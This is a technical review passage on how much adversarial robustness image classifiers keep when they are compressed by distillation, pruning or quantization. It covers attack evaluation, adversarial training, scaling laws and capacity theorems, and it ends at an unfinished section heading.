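# How much adversarial robustness survives compression into small networks

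## Robust accuracy and the three ways to shrink a network

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each of a fixed set of classes, and answers with the class that scores highest. In the 2010s researchers found that they could make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to such alterations. The most robust networks have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while many phones, cameras and sensors have room for only a few million. Engineers have three standard ways to shrink a network: distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one, pruning deletes parameters from a large one, and quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits. These techniques were developed to preserve ordinary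 accuracy, and a network can keep nearly all of that while losing much of its robustness.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 and test on the other 10,000. CIFAR-100 has the same format with 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test photographs.

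### Attacks and what they measure

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a picture $x$ that a network correctly assigns to class $c$. A second picture $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if the network assigns $z$ to any class other than $c$, $z$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, and $z$ is still a legal picture. The distance measure and the limit $\epsilon$ make up the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do.

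On CIFAR-10, the usual distance is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and the usual limit is 8/255. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (red, green and blue for each pixel) on a scale from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each one independently by up to 8. Some older papers round the limit to 0.031. The attacker normally also has the network's weights, an assumption called "white-box".

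Robust accuracy is ideally the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example exists. Nobody can compute this exactly for large networks, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound that a better attack can only lower.

The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes how the network's loss (its measure of error) changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range:

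$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the correct class, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the pulling back. PGD-20 takes twenty such steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of full size $\epsilon$.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better adversarial examples. This was roughly right for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose measured robust accuracy Croce and Hein later lowered from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, but it was badly wrong for other networks.

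The problem is gradient masking, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes as a defence's lack of useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. The examples exist, but the attack fails to find them. Masking can arise from the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. This loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. As $p_y$ approaches 1, the gradient of the loss shrinks towards zero, and eventually the computer rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the network's scores by a large constant has this effect without changing its decisions. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack and 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

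That set is AutoAttack (AA), and it has become the common standard. It contains four attacks:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far;
- the same procedure on a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision;
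- Square Attack, a random search that queries the network up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients.

A picture counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks in AutoAttack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that had no random component. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. From here on, robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack unless another attack is named.

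Ranking two networks by PGD accuracy can even put them in the wrong order. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. One run scored 24.41% under PGD-10 and 20.27% under AutoAttack, while the other scored 28.72% and 10.42%. The network with the higher PGD score was therefore about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone cut the second network's accuracy to 12.15%. When an attack that uses no gradients beats one with full access to them, gradient masking is the likely reason. The settings were milder than usual, and with a more common weight on robustness the problem appeared in at most one run in ten.

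### Training against the attack

Adversarial training is the main defence that has survived this kind of scrutiny. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For the current weights and a given training picture, the inner maximization searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss the most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses. Neither problem can be solved exactly in practice, so the trainer runs about ten PGD steps on each batch of pictures, then updates the weights once on the attacked pictures before attacking the next batch. The extra gradient computations typically make this more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

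That last estimate comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who also proposed the most widely used variant, TRADES. They split the robust error (one minus robust accuracy) into two parts: the pictures that the network gets wrong anyway, and the pictures that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of a decision boundary, where its answer changes. TRADES has one term for each part:

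$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The cross-entropy term CE rewards correct predictions on clean images. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. This term penalizes the network for changing its output under attack, whether or not that output is correct, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

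The weight $1/\lambda$, which many later papers write as $\beta$, controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a ResNet-18, a common small network, Zhang and colleagues measured 87.01% clean accuracy and 44.68% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at a weight of 1. Raising the weight to 5 lowered clean accuracy to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy to 50.64%. They also constructed an example in which the correct label flips at every interval of length $\epsilon$ along a line. A classifier that labels every point correctly then has zero robust accuracy, while one that always gives the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack. The conflict is much milder for photographs, but a method can still gain robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, so readers need to see both.

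A weight of 6 is the usual choice on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a network that reached 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.43% under a 1,000-step PGD attack. In a later evaluation with AutoAttack, the network's accuracy was 53.08%.

Longer adversarial training can make a network less robust on test images, an effect called robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, test accuracy usually improves or holds steady as training continues. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that on CIFAR-10, a network's robust test accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% just after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). It fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as robustness on the training images kept rising. On ImageNet, robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

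The finding made much of the earlier progress look smaller, because plain adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, matched the published TRADES result under PGD. Papers therefore tend to report two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), the best and the last. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with a rival's last gives the first method an unfair advantage. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports 45.83% at the best checkpoint and 43.64% at the last for a ResNet-18 under plain adversarial training, and the differences between competing methods are often no larger. Researchers who pick the best checkpoint by its score on the test images, as Rice and colleagues did, also get a slightly inflated number.

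### Distillation, pruning and quantization

In distillation a trained network, the teacher, supplies the targets for a smaller one, the student. An ordinary label names one class. The teacher gives a probability for every class, a soft label, and *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains the benefit by what those probabilities reveal: high values for several classes suggest that the picture lies near a decision boundary. Trained networks tend to put almost all the probability on one class, however, which hides this information. The remedy is to divide the scores $s_k$ by a temperature $\tau$ greater than 1 before turning them into probabilities:

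$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose a teacher gives a picture scores of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are about 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 3 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the student can learn that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck. The training loss, with $S$ for the student's probabilities and $T$ for the teacher's, is

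$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^{\tau}(x), T^{\tau}(x)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ divides the weight between the true label and the teacher. According to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the true label helps because a small network usually cannot match the soft labels exactly, and it is better for it to err towards the right answer. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the smaller gradients that a higher temperature produces. Adversarial distillation adds attacked pictures and a robust teacher to this scheme.

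Pruning typically ranks the large network's weights by some score, often their absolute size, sets the lowest to zero and trains the rest a little longer. Sparsity is the share of weights at zero, so a ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity keeps about 1.1 million of its 11.17 million weights. Unstructured pruning can remove any individual weight and usually loses the least accuracy. But the arrays keep their original shape, with zeros scattered through them, so it saves memory or time only with a storage format and hardware that can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole filters or channels, the groups of weights that each compute one feature of the picture. This leaves an ordinary, narrower network that any device can run faster, but it usually loses more accuracy for the same number of weights removed.

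Quantization keeps the same number of weights but stores each one in fewer bits. Networks normally train with 32 bits per weight, so a bit width of 8 cuts the memory to a quarter and allows 256 distinct values, while a bit width of 4 cuts it to an eighth and allows 16. Each weight is rounded to the nearest allowed value, and many schemes also round the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. The rounding can be done after training or simulated during training so that the weights adapt to it (quantization-aware training). Rounding is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so quantization-aware training uses an approximate gradient instead, and a careless attack on a quantized network can run into gradient masking.

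### The networks and the measures

The usual students are ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones, and the teachers are mostly wide residual networks (WRNs). In WRN-34-10, the 34 is the depth in layers and the 10 is the width, as a multiple of the number of channels in a basic residual network. The parameter count grows roughly in proportion to depth and to the square of width. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) lists a WRN-34-20 at 184.53 million parameters, four times as many as a WRN-34-10, and the much deeper but narrower WRN-82-8 at 79.13 million. The parameter counts below come from the same paper, except the one for MobileNetV2, which is approximate and varies a little between implementations. The memory figures assume four bytes per parameter.

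| Network | Parameters | Memory at 32 bits | Size relative to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (10 classes) | about 2.3M | 9 MB | 0.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.17M | 45 MB | 1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.48M | 146 MB | 3.3 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46.16M | 185 MB | 4.1 |
| WRN-70-16 | 266.80M | 1,067 MB | 23.9 |
| WRN-94-16 | 365.92M | 1,464 MB | 32.8 |

"How much robustness survives" can mean several things. Let $R_T$ be the teacher's robust accuracy, $R_S$ the student's, and $R_0$ that of the same small network trained without a teacher.

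- The robustness gap is $R_T - R_S$, in percentage points.
- Retention is $R_S / R_T$.
- The gap closed is $(R_S - R_0)/(R_T - R_0)$, the share of the teacher's lead that teaching recovered.

For pruning and quantization, the gap and retention compare the compressed network with the uncompressed one instead of with a teacher. The measures can disagree, as in a hypothetical example with one student on an easier dataset and another on a harder one.

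| | Teacher | Small network alone | Student | Robustness gap | Retention | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 60% | 50% | 54% | 6 points | 90% | 40% |
| Student B | 30% | 22% | 26% | 4 points | 87% | 50% |

Student A scores higher on retention, and student B scores higher on the other two measures. Retention makes students look best because it includes robustness that the small network would have had without a teacher. Network A reaches 83% of its teacher's robust accuracy when trained alone. The gap closed corrects for this, but it depends heavily on how well the small network was trained alone. Zi and colleagues got 45.83% from a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and 49.23% with TRADES. Their teacher reached 53.08%, which leaves a gap of 7.25 points in the first case and 3.85 in the second, so the same student would close a larger share of the gap when measured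 against the weaker baseline.

None of the three replaces the student's own robust accuracy, which is what the phone's owner gets. If student A switched to a teacher with 70% robust accuracy and its own rose to 56%, its gap would widen from 6 points to 14 and its retention would drop to 80%, even though it had become more robust.

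## Experiments on network size, training data and robust accuracy

A small network may be less robust than a large one because it has too few parameters to represent a robust classifier, or because it was trained on too little data to learn one. In the first case compression must reduce robustness, while in the second better training could recover much of the loss. Experiments since 2016 have produced evidence for both explanations, and which one applies depends a good deal on how small the network is.

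### Early experiments on network size

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, brought adversarial training to ImageNet with Inception v3, a standard classifier of the time. They attacked half of the 32 pictures in each batch, using a single gradient step towards the class the network scored lowest. To study the effect of network size, they multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2 and trained each version twice, once with attacked pictures and once without. Bigger networks are also more accurate on clean pictures, so they measured robustness as accuracy on attacked pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones.

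Without adversarial training, a medium-sized network had the best ratio. With adversarial training, the ratio kept rising with size and came close to 1 against single-step attacks at twice the usual width. Making the network deeper by two blocks of layers also raised accuracy under a single-step attack from 74.5% to 75.6% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, and clean accuracy from 77.6% to 78.1%.

This robustness did not extend to stronger attacks. An attack that took many small steps within the same limit cut the accuracy of the standard-size adversarially trained network to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but found no benefit and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Their experiment is good evidence that size helps against a weak attack, but they only conjectured that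 it helps against PGD.

Mądry and colleagues successfully trained networks against PGD on smaller datasets, but found that this training fails below a certain network size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they began with a tiny network with one layer of 2 filters, one of 4, and a hidden layer of 64 units, then doubled its size repeatedly. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits accurately when trained on clean images, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. A fixed answer is right for about one digit in ten and no attack can change it, so training settles on one when the network cannot do better under attack.

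They explain this geometrically. Under the L-infinity limit, the permitted changes to each picture form a cube around it. An ordinary classifier needs a boundary that separates the pictures, which are points, and a simple boundary may do this while cutting through many of the cubes. A robust classifier needs a boundary that passes between the cubes, which can be far more complicated.

A CIFAR-10 experiment compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide, and the wider network again had lower loss under attack. Adversarial training still reduced the wide network's clean accuracy, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%.

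The collapse on MNIST is striking, but it occurred in networks with about ten thousand parameters. Adversarial training works on a ResNet-18, which has about a thousand times as many. The MNIST result shows that a minimum size exists, but not that it is close to the size of the networks engineers want to put on phones.

A later replication, *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022), adds little on this point because it used only ordinary training. An undefended network's resistance to attack is a poor guide to how robust adversarial training could make it. Borji trained 26 small networks of roughly 10,000 to 1,000,000 parameters on three datasets. Accuracy under attack generally rose with the parameter count and then levelled off, though some larger networks did worse than smaller ones. The trend was weaker but still present after he divided by clean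 accuracy.

### Wider networks and stability under attack

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct challenge to the idea that wider networks are better. Like TRADES, it separates accuracy on clean pictures from resistance to change. It measures resistance by perturbation stability, which is the share of test pictures on which the attack cannot change the network's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

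They trained 34-layer wide residual networks of three widths with TRADES on CIFAR-10, varying the weight on the robustness term from 6 to 21. The robust accuracies below were measured under the PGD-20 attack. The parameter counts for the two narrower networks are estimates that assume the count grows with the square of width.

| Network | Parameters | Stability at weight 6 | Robust accuracy at weight 6 | Best robust accuracy | Weight that gave it |
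|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | about 0.5M | 69.33% | 47.81% | 48.01% | 9 |
| WRN-34-5 | about 11.5M | 68.27% | 54.45% | 55.61% | 12 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46.2M | 67.25% | 54.18% | 56.43% | 18 |

At the usual weight of 6, stability falls as width grows. The widest network is more accurate on clean images than the middle one (84.90% against 84.44%) but slightly less robust, though the difference in robustness is within the variation between runs. When each width uses its own best weight, the widest network performs best. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in plain adversarial training after adding an adjustable weight to it.

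They also gave a theoretical argument. An attack can raise the loss by at most $\epsilon$ times the steepest slope of the loss near the picture, and they derived an upper bound on that slope that grows with the square root of the width. However, an upper bound alone cannot show that wide networks are less stable, and the derivation assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values. Better evidence comes from their estimates of the slopes during training, which were steeper in wider networks.

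Zhang and colleagues had tuned their loss weight on a small network and reused it on a large one, which understated how robust the large one could be. Wu and colleagues proposed a method that automatically raises the weight during training to keep the balance between the two parts of the loss that worked best on a narrow network. A WRN-34-10 trained this way reached 54.73% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size. The method took 50 GPU hours, including tuning the narrow network, compared with 192 for an exhaustive search.

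Wide networks are indeed less stable, but that is a reason to tune them properly and hardly a reason to choose narrow ones. In the table, the WRN-34-5 has a quarter of the parameters of the WRN-34-10 and trails it by less than one point under PGD-20. Under FAB, the most damaging of the four attacks that Wu and colleagues ran separately, the WRN-34-5 scored 52.55% at best and the WRN-34-10 scored 54.06%. The WRN-34-1, with a hundredth of the WRN-34-10's parameters, reached only 44.31%. With only CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, then, robustness falls slowly as networks shrink from 46 million parameters to 11 million, and steeply somewhere below that.

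The WRN-34-5 is also about the size of a ResNet-18, so the two allow a rough comparison of architectures. Zi and colleagues measured 49.23% for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, about three points below the WRN-34-5's score under FAB. Part of that difference comes from the training recipe, and part from the test, since the full AutoAttack set would lower the WRN's figure further. Still, a deep, narrow network with 11 million parameters may well be more robust than a shallow, wide one, so comparisons of small networks should account for depth and width as well as parameter count.

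### A formula for size, data and data quality

Most of these comparisons held the training data fixed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) varied network size and data together over 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. They used eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters, and 5 million to 100 million training pictures. Almost all the pictures came from generative models, which learn from real photographs to produce similar new ones. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each picture only once, so larger datasets added new pictures rather than repeats. All runs used TRADES with a weight of 5 and ten attack steps.

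They also varied the quality of the generated pictures, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and is 0 when the two match. Their seven generator settings had FIDs ranging from 1.65, the best, to 35.54.

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a network's loss to its size and its training data, and researchers had already fitted them to language models. Bartoldson and colleagues took the standard form and made two of its constants depend on FID. With $N$ for parameters, $D$ for training pictures, $F$ for FID and their fitted constants filled in, it reads

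$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

Here $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. The $N$ term is the loss added by limited network size, and the $D$ term is the loss added by limited training data. Doubling the parameters shrinks the $N$ term by about 15%, and doubling the number of training images shrinks the $D$ term by about 15%. The remaining term is a floor that neither a larger network nor more data can lower. Lower-quality training images raise this floor and reduce the multiplier on the $D$ term, because adding more of them helps less.

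Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the size and data constants on pictures from their best generator, and the quality constants on pictures from three other generators. The formula predicted the losses on two generators they had held back. The formula fitted badly when they included the worst generator, and they needed a more complicated form to cover it.

The linear formula $1.2575 - 0.7496L$ converts loss $L$ to accuracy. With perfect images and unlimited network size and data, it gives about 90%, and with the best actual generator about 84%. The table below applies the formula to three network sizes at the best generator's quality. The results are for the PGD attack and tend to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

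| Parameters | 10M pictures | 100M pictures | 500M pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2M (ResNet-18 size) | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 46.2M (WRN-34-10) | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| 266.8M (WRN-70-16) | 65% | 71% | 73% |

The formula adds the penalties, so more data improves small and large networks equally, and the gap between the top and bottom rows is about 5.4 points in every column. Increasing the dataset tenfold from 10 million images improves any network by five or six points, about as much as going from the ResNet-18's size to a network 24 times larger.

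Even this is optimistic for small networks. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula without networks under 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good pictures, because these underfit and had higher losses than the formula predicts. They report that including those runs barely changes the constants. But the top row's second and third columns are best read as upper estimates, and the true gap between small and large networks probably widens as the data grow.

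Some of the robustness that even the best networks lack seems to be due to the test rather than the networks. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had defeated their best network. If people would get all the other pictures right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very near the formula's limit. The team judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid, because they had come to look like a different class or like nothing in particular. This evidence is limited, since only three people classified the pictures and all of them belonged to the team.

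### Smaller networks trained for longer

The formula also indicates how to spend a fixed amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a run of adversarial training takes close to $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations. Minimizing the loss under that constraint gives a best size and a best dataset for each budget $C$:

$$N^* \propto C^{0.48}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{0.52}$$

With four times the computation, a team should roughly double the size of both the network and the dataset. Two other ways of fitting the data gave exponents for network size between 0.47 and 0.56 when the generated images were good. With the worst generator, the exponent rose to 0.73, so when the images are poor, extra computation is better used to add parameters.

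By this standard, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had been too big. The previous record for robust accuracy among plain wide residual networks (WRNs) was 70.69%, set by a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with only 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. Another group had redesigned the network's layers and improved on the old record by only 0.38 points. Bartoldson's team then used more computation to train a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters on 500 million samples, which reached 73.71%. Enormous networks had therefore seemed necessary partly because they were trained on too little data.

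Developers who want a smaller network can go below the best size and compensate by training on more data. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, halving the network increases computation by only about 10%, because the smaller network needs roughly 2.2 times as many images but takes half as much computation to process each one.

As the network shrinks further, the data and computation needed to match a larger one rise quickly. The formula and its published constants imply that a network of ResNet-18 size would need roughly 40 to 70 times as many images and six to ten times the computation to match the 79-million-parameter network. The range is wide because the constants are rounded. Below about 4 or 5 million parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds the large network's size and data penalties combined, so no quantity of images of that quality can close the gap. MobileNetV2, at 2.3 million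 parameters, is below that threshold. These figures extrapolate below the smallest network in the study, which had 6 million parameters, and into the range where small networks underfit, so the real requirements are likely to be higher.

Bartoldson and colleagues recommend testing their findings on different datasets and architectures, such as transformers on ImageNet. The constants may not carry over, and the size at which a network stops being "small" could be quite different on ImageNet.

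### Whether data or parameters are the bottleneck

The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that training data matters more than network size at ordinary sizes. Their WRN-34-10 reached 54.73% robust accuracy on the standard training set. With extra unlabelled pictures, a somewhat smaller WRN-28-10 reached 60.02%, a gain of more than five points. Doubling that network's width, which roughly quadruples its parameters, added another 1.8 points.

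Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue the point more generally. They worked with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose design guarantees that the output never moves further than the input does. This makes it possible to prove for individual pictures that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that are correctly classified with such a proof. They also limit the attacker differently from usual, to a straight-line distance of 36/255 over all the pixel values together.

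In one experiment, networks were trained on different-sized subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Increasing computation on the same data helped much less, and the gains shrank as computation grew.

Prach and Lampert then tested whether the networks' capacity limited their robust accuracy. They turned off data augmentation, such as random crops and flips, trained for 3,000 passes over the data, and found that the networks could fit the training images robustly. One network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set even against changes of size 1, about seven times the usual limit. The same networks did far worse on test images. Networks without enough capacity could not have fitted the training set, so the poor test results were a failure to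 generalize. Prach and Lampert conclude only that the networks are big enough for the data that exist now, and they expect larger networks to help if the data grow by a few orders of magnitude.

They argue that robust training needs so many pictures because it cannot use faint patterns. They re-expressed the CIFAR-10 pictures along 3,072 directions and discarded the 512 along which the pictures vary most. The remaining directions held only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on them still classified about 85% of test pictures correctly. An attacker can overwrite such faint patterns with small changes, so a robust network has to do without them. The strong patterns are a poor substitute, since an ordinary network given only the 16 strongest directions, which carry 72% of the variation, fitted over 99% of its training pictures but classified only about 43% of test pictures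 correctly.

These results are consistent with the collapse that Mądry and colleagues saw. Their smallest networks could not fit the training digits under attack, and more digits would not have helped, whereas Prach and Lampert's networks could fit their training data. Prach and Lampert reported certified accuracy under a different distance measure, so their result does not settle the question for the usual setting of AutoAttack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, but it agrees with the effect of extra data there.

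### What a network of ResNet-18 size can reach

A small network can reach at least 58.50% robust accuracy without a teacher. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for AutoAttack results, lists a network with 12.55 million parameters, 12% more than a standard ResNet-18, that achieved this after training on 100 million generated images.

That is nine points above the 49.23% that Zi and colleagues got from a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on the ordinary training set. It is also higher than the 54.73% of the carefully tuned WRN-34-10, which is almost four times as large, and well above the 41.08% to 52.21% that Lee and Chung got from ResNet-18 students distilled on CIFAR-10 with four robust teachers.

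The comparison is not controlled, because the networks differ slightly in size and considerably in training recipe. The generated images may therefore not account for the whole difference in robust accuracy. Whatever the cause, about 12 million parameters are enough for 58.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a student of similar size that stops at 52% has not reached the limit of its capacity.

Larger networks also benefit from generated images. One of Lee and Chung's teacher networks, a WRN-28-10 also trained on generated data, reaches 63.38% robust accuracy. The 12.55-million-parameter network has about a third of the teacher's parameters and 92% of its robust accuracy. This 4.9-point gap is about twice what Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts for networks of these sizes trained on equal data, which fits their observation that small networks underfit when the dataset is large.

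It is uncertain how much higher robust accuracy could go in a network this small. The formula gives about 65% for 12.55 million parameters, 100 million images and the best generator in the study, after subtracting a point for the stronger attack. Underfitting makes that figure optimistic, and researchers have already reached 58.50%, so the ceiling at this dataset size probably lies between the two. The best of Lee and Chung's student networks is six points below even the lower figure, and network size does not rule out closing that gap.

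## Theorems on the capacity that robustness requires

A theorem could show that no training method or teacher will ever make a small network match a large one in robustness, whereas experiments can only show that nobody has managed it yet. Researchers have proved several results of this kind since 2019, under quite different assumptions. In all of them, $n$ is the number of training pictures and $d$ is the number of values in each picture, so CIFAR-10 has $n$ = 50,000 and $d$ = 3,072. A quantity "of order $nd$" is $nd$ times some constant, which the proofs usually leave unspecified, and many of them also drop logarithmic factors.

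### Fitting every training point robustly

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, measure capacity by VC dimension. Varying an architecture's weights produces a set of classifiers. This set "shatters" a group of points if, for every way of giving the points two labels, at least one classifier gets all the labels right. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the set can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can shatter some groups of three points but no group of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

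An architecture that can fit any labels on any $n$ points needs a VC dimension of at least $n$, and a VC dimension of order $n \log n$ is enough. Gao and colleagues also require the network to give the right label everywhere in a ball of radius $\delta$ around each point, where the points are more than $2\delta$ apart so the balls don't overlap. They prove that the VC dimension must then be at least of order $nd$.

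The proof constructs a set of $nd/2$ points that any such architecture shatters. The set consists of $n/2$ clusters placed far apart, each with $d$ points very close to its centre. For any labelling of the points, a hyperplane separates the positive points in each cluster from the negative ones. Because each cluster is tiny compared with $\delta$, one ball of radius $\delta$ can cover its positive points and another, on the other side of the hyperplane, its negative points, for a total of $n$ balls. An architecture that can robustly fit any $n$ points can label all $n$ balls correctly, and therefore all $nd/2$ points.

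A network's VC dimension can grow with the square of its parameter count, though at a fixed depth it grows roughly in proportion. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, point out that the theorem therefore guarantees only that a robust network needs at least about $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is about 12,400, and MobileNetV2 has nearly 200 times as many.

Gao and colleagues' theorem also allows the balls to nearly touch, which corresponds to a very strong attack. Kim and colleagues let the attack strength vary. They measure it with a ratio $\rho$, the attack radius divided by half the smallest distance between two points with different labels, so 0 means no attack and 1 means the balls touch. If $\rho$ is below $1/(5n\sqrt{d})$, robust fitting needs no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10 that limit is about 0.00000007,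 so this case has little practical use.

For larger $\rho$, their bounds leave a wide gap. Under Euclidean distance, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a dataset of CIFAR-10's size can require about 100,000 parameters at $\rho = 0.1$, while about 47 million always suffice. At $\rho = 0.5$, these figures rise to 2.4 million and 29 billion. A ResNet-18's parameter count falls within both ranges. Even the lower figures assume that every unit in the first layer has its own weights, but convolutional networks share weights across units. A ResNet-18's first layer, for example, computes 65,536 values from 1,728 weights.

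### Tasks that simple classifiers solve only without an attacker

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks where a simple classifier is accurate but no simple classifier is robust. In the first, the label is +1 or −1, and each of many inputs equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. A classifier that takes the sign of the sum of the inputs is almost always right, because the small biases accumulate. But an attacker who can move each input by 0.5 can shift the sum by half the number of inputs, which is much more than the accumulated bias. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier (one that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold) has the same weakness. Rounding each input to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes the attack completely.

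Rounding takes little computation, so Nakkiran adds a task where robustness requires much more. The input contains a string of random bits, and the label is a function of those bits so irregular that no program can predict it noticeably better than chance without exponential running time. One extra input faintly encodes the label. A classifier that uses this signal is never wrong on clean data, but once an attacker erases it, the classifier has to compute the function from the bits. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests substituting one that is merely too hard for networks of a given size.

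That milder version is the worrying one for compression, because a large network might compute the hard function while a small one with identical clean accuracy uses only the faint signal. The construction proves that this can happen. It is not evidence that photographs have this structure, though the faint patterns that Prach and Lampert found in CIFAR-10 suggest they might.

Nakkiran's first task also shows a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy among linear classifiers that add up a subset of the inputs. Those that use more inputs are more accurate on clean data but easier to attack. Other classifiers can achieve both kinds of accuracy on the same task. Some of the clean accuracy that a small network loses under adversarial training may likewise be lost because of the network's limited capacity, in which case a larger network would not lose it.

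### The law of robustness

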